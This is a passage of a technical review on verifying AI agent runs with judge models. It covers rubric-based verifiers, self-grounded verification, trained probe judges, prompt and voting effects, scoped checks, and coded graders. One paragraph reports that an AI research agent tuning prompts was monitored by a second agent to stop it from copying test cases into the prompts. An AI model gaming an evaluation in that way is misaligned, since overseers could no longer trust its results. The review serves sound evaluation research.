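| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier, rubrics by GPT-5.2 | 7% | 25% | 0.66 |

With either model, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds. The last two rows come closest to isolating the rubric's effect. When GPT-5.2 wrote the rubrics, o4-mini accepted about four failed runs instead of nine, and it did not reject any additional successful runs. The same change barely affected GPT-4o, whose kappa went from 0.53 to 0.54. A better rubric may therefore help only some judges, although a difference of five runs is too small to be sure.

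The main drawback is the computation required. Verifying a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, 47 of which only rated the screenshots' relevance, which a smaller model can do in parallel. The finished verifier still rejects about a third of successful runs. No part of its design addresses checks borrowed from other tasks, even though it applies about 2,000 lines of prompt instructions to very different tasks.

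### Letting an AI agent improve the verifier

The study's first author wrote those prompts by hand, over three weeks and 32 experiments. Rosset and colleagues then tested whether an AI research agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, could do the same work. They deleted the prompts but left the program code and a description of the design principles. The agent could edit the prompts, run the verifier on the 140 internal runs and compare its verdicts with the human labels. The system undid any change that raised the false acceptance rate, and a second agent checked that the first agent wasn't copying test cases into the prompts.

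After about a day, the research agent reached a kappa of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the human expert. Rosset and colleagues call this 70 percent of expert quality in 5 percent of the time, but the 70 percent is a rough figure, since the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 79 percent. The agent mostly made small changes, such as adjusting a threshold or rewording a rule after a single failure. The expert's biggest gains came from general rules, such as separating minor faults from critical ones.

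In a second experiment, the research agent started from the expert's best version and improved it. The most effective change was to pass the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If the score was 95 percent or more, the judge had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run. This makes it harder to reject a good run over something the user never requested. It could also lead the judge to overlook more constraints, because a rubric that omits a stated requirement will give a high score to a run that violates it.

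Another change addressed rules in the prompt that the judge didn't apply. The judge already had to fill in a field before giving its verdict, and the agent expanded this field to include checks of several named rules. This should help with overlooked constraints, but a judge that has to consider a rule about shopping carts on every task may also apply it where it doesn't belong.

In the eighth round of the experiment, the system rejected a set of changes because kappa had fallen. A rerun of the unchanged verifier in the ninth round showed that the earlier high score had been lucky, and in the tenth the system accepted the changes it had rejected. Because scores vary by chance, a developer who tests each change only once will keep some useless changes and discard some good ones.

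### Describing success before judging the run

Self-grounded verification is a cheaper way to keep the run from influencing the standard. It addresses overlooked constraints, especially those that a judge excuses because of agreement bias. Andrade and colleagues prompt the same model twice:

1. The model sees the task and the first screenshot, and describes in general terms what good behaviour would look like.
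2. The model sees the task, the whole trajectory and its own description, and gives a verdict.

One of their tasks is to add the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart. If the model describes what this involves before seeing the run, its description may include comparing prices and deciding what counts as opaque. It can more easily generate reasons to accept the case in the cart if it sees the run first. This method needs only one extra model call and no training because, unlike the Universal Verifier, it doesn't turn the description into a list of scored checks.

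Andrade and colleagues report that their methods raised the share of failures detected by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. Feedback from the verifier during the run also raised task success by 9 points for a web agent on VisualWebArena, 5 for a desktop agent on OSWorld, and 8 for a robot that had to hang up a tool. These gains in task success are useful evidence because they don't depend only on how often the verifier agrees with a set of labels.

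The description of good behaviour can make the judge too strict if it includes one particular way of doing the task. If it says that the agent should sort the phone cases by price, the judge may treat sorting as a requirement, though the task never stated it, and reject an agent that found the cheapest one by reading the whole list. Andrade and colleagues name this trade-off between leniency and strictness as a difficulty in evaluating verifiers.

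The reported gains could come from judges that also wrongly reject somewhat more successful runs. Suppose that 78 percent of runs fail, as in the OSWorld runs in this study, and that the share of failures a judge detects rises by 25 percentage points. If the judge accepts the same successful runs as before, its accuracy rises by 19.5 points. If accuracy rises by only 14 points, the judge must also reject another quarter of all successful runs. This case is hypothetical because the two reported maximum gains may come from different judges.

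### Training the judge to choose its checks

In VeriCUA, the judge writes the checks and a second model, the probe, inspects the live software to settle any that remain unresolved. Wang and colleagues trained the judge to decide what to check and when to stop. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge without this training, had the probe compare all the slides, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. The trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes and stopped once the probe found one.

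This probe efficiently catches violations of "every" requirements, which judges often test on only a few cases. If every slide must have notes, the probe can prove that the run failed by finding one slide without them, but it has to check all the slides to prove that the run succeeded.

The judge first learned by imitating another model's verification records and then through reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

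| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let p be the chance that the judge is right without probing, and q the chance that it is right after probing. If it always reaches a verdict, the expected rewards are

- without the probe: p − 0.7 × (1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7
- with the probe: 0.7q − 0.3 × (1 − q) = q − 0.3.

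If probing always gives the right answer, the judge should skip it only when at least 82 percent sure. If probing is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold falls to about 76 percent. The rewards are the same for false acceptances and false rejections, so a developer who considers one worse would have to change the values.

Wang and colleagues compared the trained judge, which has four billion parameters, with much larger models. The table shows how often, in percent, each judge agreed with the benchmarks' checking programs.

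| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 with examples | Small judge, untrained | Small judge, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 81.40 | 73.73 | 82.00 |
| MobileWorld | 66.25 | 73.50 | 77.50 |
| WebArena-Verified | 58.50 | 61.50 | 62.75 |
| Average | 68.72 | 69.58 | 74.08 |

The trained judge averaged 5.36 points higher than GPT-5.4 and used 47.6 to 59.8 percent fewer probe tokens. Most of the lead comes from the 100 phone runs in MobileWorld, where the small judge was already ahead before training. The average gives the three benchmarks equal weight, although OSWorld supplied 414 of the 614 runs. If every run counted equally, the lead would be about three points.

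Training itself added 4.50 points to the small judge's average. On OSWorld, imitation raised agreement from 73.73 to 79.41 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 82.00. An even smaller judge, with about a billion parameters, improved from 50.51 to 71.62 percent on average, so a developer may not need a large model to verify runs.

These gains probably come mostly from better evidence. In the earlier Presenter Console case, the trained judge gave the probe the setting's location. Without it, the probe took nine steps and never found the setting. Better evidence can't fix an unjustified check, though, and the training didn't directly penalise such checks.

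The method also needs software that is still running and training tasks that already have checking programs. If those programs reject good runs, the judge can learn to reject them too. Wang and colleagues used 16 GPUs for the reinforcement learning, half to update the judge and half to generate its verdicts.

### Changing the prompt, the batch size or the number of votes

A developer can also leave the verifier as it is and change how the judge is asked for verdicts. Peng and colleagues tested three such changes on six models, using a fifth of RuVerBench. They first compared their standard prompt with a strict one and a flexible one. The strict prompt required the output to satisfy a check explicitly and completely, which should make the judge overlook fewer constraints. The flexible prompt accepted equivalent wording, which should make it impose fewer unstated requirements. The table shows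 the change in balanced accuracy, in points.

| Judge | Research, flexible | Research, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

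In coding, the strict prompt improved three judges and made the other three worse, while the flexible prompt hurt five of the six. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The two weakest coding judges did gain the most from the strict prompt, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points. Another possible explanation is that the strict prompt helps judges that were too lenient and hurts those that were already strict. Comparing the two error rates under each prompt would show whether this is right.

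The smaller changes could be due to chance. A fifth of the coding set contains only about seven unsatisfied checks per category, so a different verdict on one of them would change a judge's overall score by almost two points.

The second test was batching, or giving the judge several checks in one call. In deep research, this had small and mixed effects. In coding, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five checks, often by ten points or more. This is consistent with the earlier result that grading criteria one at a time made little difference for medical answers, since those answers are short, while evidence about a coding run may be scattered over tens of thousands of tokens.

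Avoiding batches also uses many more tokens, because the judge has to read the whole trajectory again in each call. The average coding trajectory has 49,400 tokens, so testing ten checks separately takes nearly half a million tokens, and testing them two per call takes about 250,000. Batching probably makes overlooked constraints more likely, since the judge has to track more requirements at once, but Peng and colleagues measured only overall accuracy.

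The third test was majority voting, in which the same model judges a check several times and the most common verdict wins. Accuracy improved in both domains, more in coding, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. Voting reduces random variation but can't correct an error that the judge makes consistently.

A short calculation shows why. If a judge is right about a check with probability p each time, and the votes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

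3p² − 2p³.

A judge that is right 80 percent of the time improves to about 90 percent with three votes and 94 percent with five. But if a borrowed check makes it wrong 80 percent of the time, three votes reduce its chance of being right from 20 to about 10 percent. Voting therefore does little to reduce the three errors when they come from a fixed prompt or a habit from training, and it multiplies the cost by the number of votes. Votes from different models might help more, because the leading models in this study made mostly different mistakes. Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by one model.

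### Attaching conditions to stored checks

None of these remedies specifically prevents transferred checks. A more direct approach is to store each check with the conditions under which it applies, and skip it when they aren't met. Liu and colleagues' robot verifier already stores a condition with each of its skills. *CAVE-Mem* (Li, 2026) describes a more detailed version for systems that answer questions about long conversations and documents.

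These systems can store lessons from earlier questions, such as "prefer a concise answer". That lesson helps when the question asks for a place, but it can do harm when the question asks for a reason, because the short answer may leave out an essential part. In Li's method, a lesson can change an answer only if it passes four tests:

- **Source:** the lesson suits the kind of material, such as a conversation or a novel.
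- **Answer:** it preserves the kind of answer the question asks for, such as a date or a reason.
- **Evidence:** the change stays within the evidence that the system has retrieved.
- **Benefit:** lessons of this type have improved answers to other questions.

If a lesson fails any test, the system keeps its original answer. A lesson's benefit is the score with it minus the score without it. For LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, Li estimated this benefit from conversations other than the one being tested.

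With GPT-4o-mini, the method scored 60.35 on LoCoMo, based on word overlap with reference answers. The best other system scored 54.50, and a system that reused experience without these conditions scored 53.88. The method rarely intervened on some benchmarks. On one set of questions about long stories, it changed 16 of 300 answers, and the score rose from 38.73 to 39.37.

Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, apply a similar idea to the procedures agents use to check their own work. Their system learns new procedures from a few long tasks and limits each one to a kind of task, such as repairing software. Before testing new procedures, it rejects any that contain facts about the tasks it learned from. On PathBench, a benchmark that includes identifying cell types, it rejected 5 of 19 proposed procedures for this reason.

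One of their results closely resembles a transferred check. A procedure that added reference notes to every task failed the admission test because a task of another kind got worse. The same procedure passed when the system limited it to repair tasks. This is a single case, but it shows that narrowing a procedure's scope can keep its benefit without the harm.

Parashar and colleagues also tried procedures that re-examined every finished answer. On one benchmark, these corrected five wrong answers and spoiled nine right ones, and on another they corrected two and spoiled six. The successful procedures checked intermediate results against recorded evidence, or required a test before the agent first changed a file. A reward verifier usually has to check at the riskier stage, after the run has finished, although it changes the verdict and not the answer.

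Neither Li nor Parashar and colleagues test their conditions on reward verifiers. A judge's check that a file has been saved could apply only when the user will receive the result as a file. A developer could estimate the benefit by comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the check on labelled runs from other tasks. This would require more labelled data, and if the condition is too narrow, the judge would skip the check on tasks that need it, replacing one error, a transferred check, with another, an overlooked constraint.

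### Replacing the judge with code

A developer can also avoid some of the judge's errors by writing checks as code, because an agent's explanation can't change the result of a coded check, but the code tests only what the developer thought of.

Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, examined this weakness using office tasks from Scale AI's own training data, in fields such as finance, law and engineering. They had coding models write 603 checking programs, and all of them gave full marks to the reference answers. Then they took 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each document to a wrong one. None of the 38 programs failed the document:

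- 25 programs still gave full marks.
- 13 programs noticed the error, but the overall score fell by only 0.4 to 10.7 percent.

The first group overlooked a constraint, while the second had a suitable check but averaged it with so many others that it had almost no effect on the score. Shi and colleagues recommend making such checks a condition for passing, so that a document with the wrong main figure fails even if everything else is right. The remaining checks can still give partial credit, which provides a more useful training signal.

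This makes it more important that the check is justified. An unstated requirement does limited harm if it only lowers an average by a few points, but if it is a condition for passing, every run that doesn't meet it fails. Checks written in code can already be too strict in this way. In one OSWorld 2.0 task about scheduling a meeting, a small difference in timing or formatting can reduce the agent's score to zero.

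Shi and colleagues changed the key numbers only for coded checks, so their experiment doesn't show whether a judge would have caught the errors. They did find other problems with judges. For example, their judge gave three copies of the same work scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, whereas a program gave all three the same score.

In another case, a judge gave the correct reference answer for a financial memo only 0.5. The judge read extracted text that left out the memo's charts, yet it marked the items about the charts as correct, even though it wrote that it couldn't verify them. More careful checks would not have solved this, because the judge had no access to the charts. After the team added a model that could read them, the reference answer scored 0.98. The improved judge also detected that another model had drawn a loss as a gain, and lowered that model's score to 0.35.

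The results for code look much worse than those of Wei and colleagues, whose coded checks agreed with human annotators more often than a judge did. This may be because Wei and colleagues had corrected their checks using other runs, while the 603 programs had only had to accept a correct answer, which a program that accepts everything would also do.

Shi and colleagues propose that people write the rubric, a program test whatever it can test accurately, and a judge handle the rest, such as layout and the quality of an argument. Before using a program, the developer gives it a faulty document and confirms that the score falls. The programs agreed with the judge on 99.5 percent of the items that the judge had passed. That figure excludes items the judge marked as failed, and the team gives no error rate for the combined verifier.

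The combination costs more than either method alone because it needs rubrics written by people, task-specific programs and a capable model for the remaining checks. Testing with faulty documents finds only overlooked constraints, so the developer still needs varied correct documents, such as one with the same figures in a different layout, to find unstated requirements.
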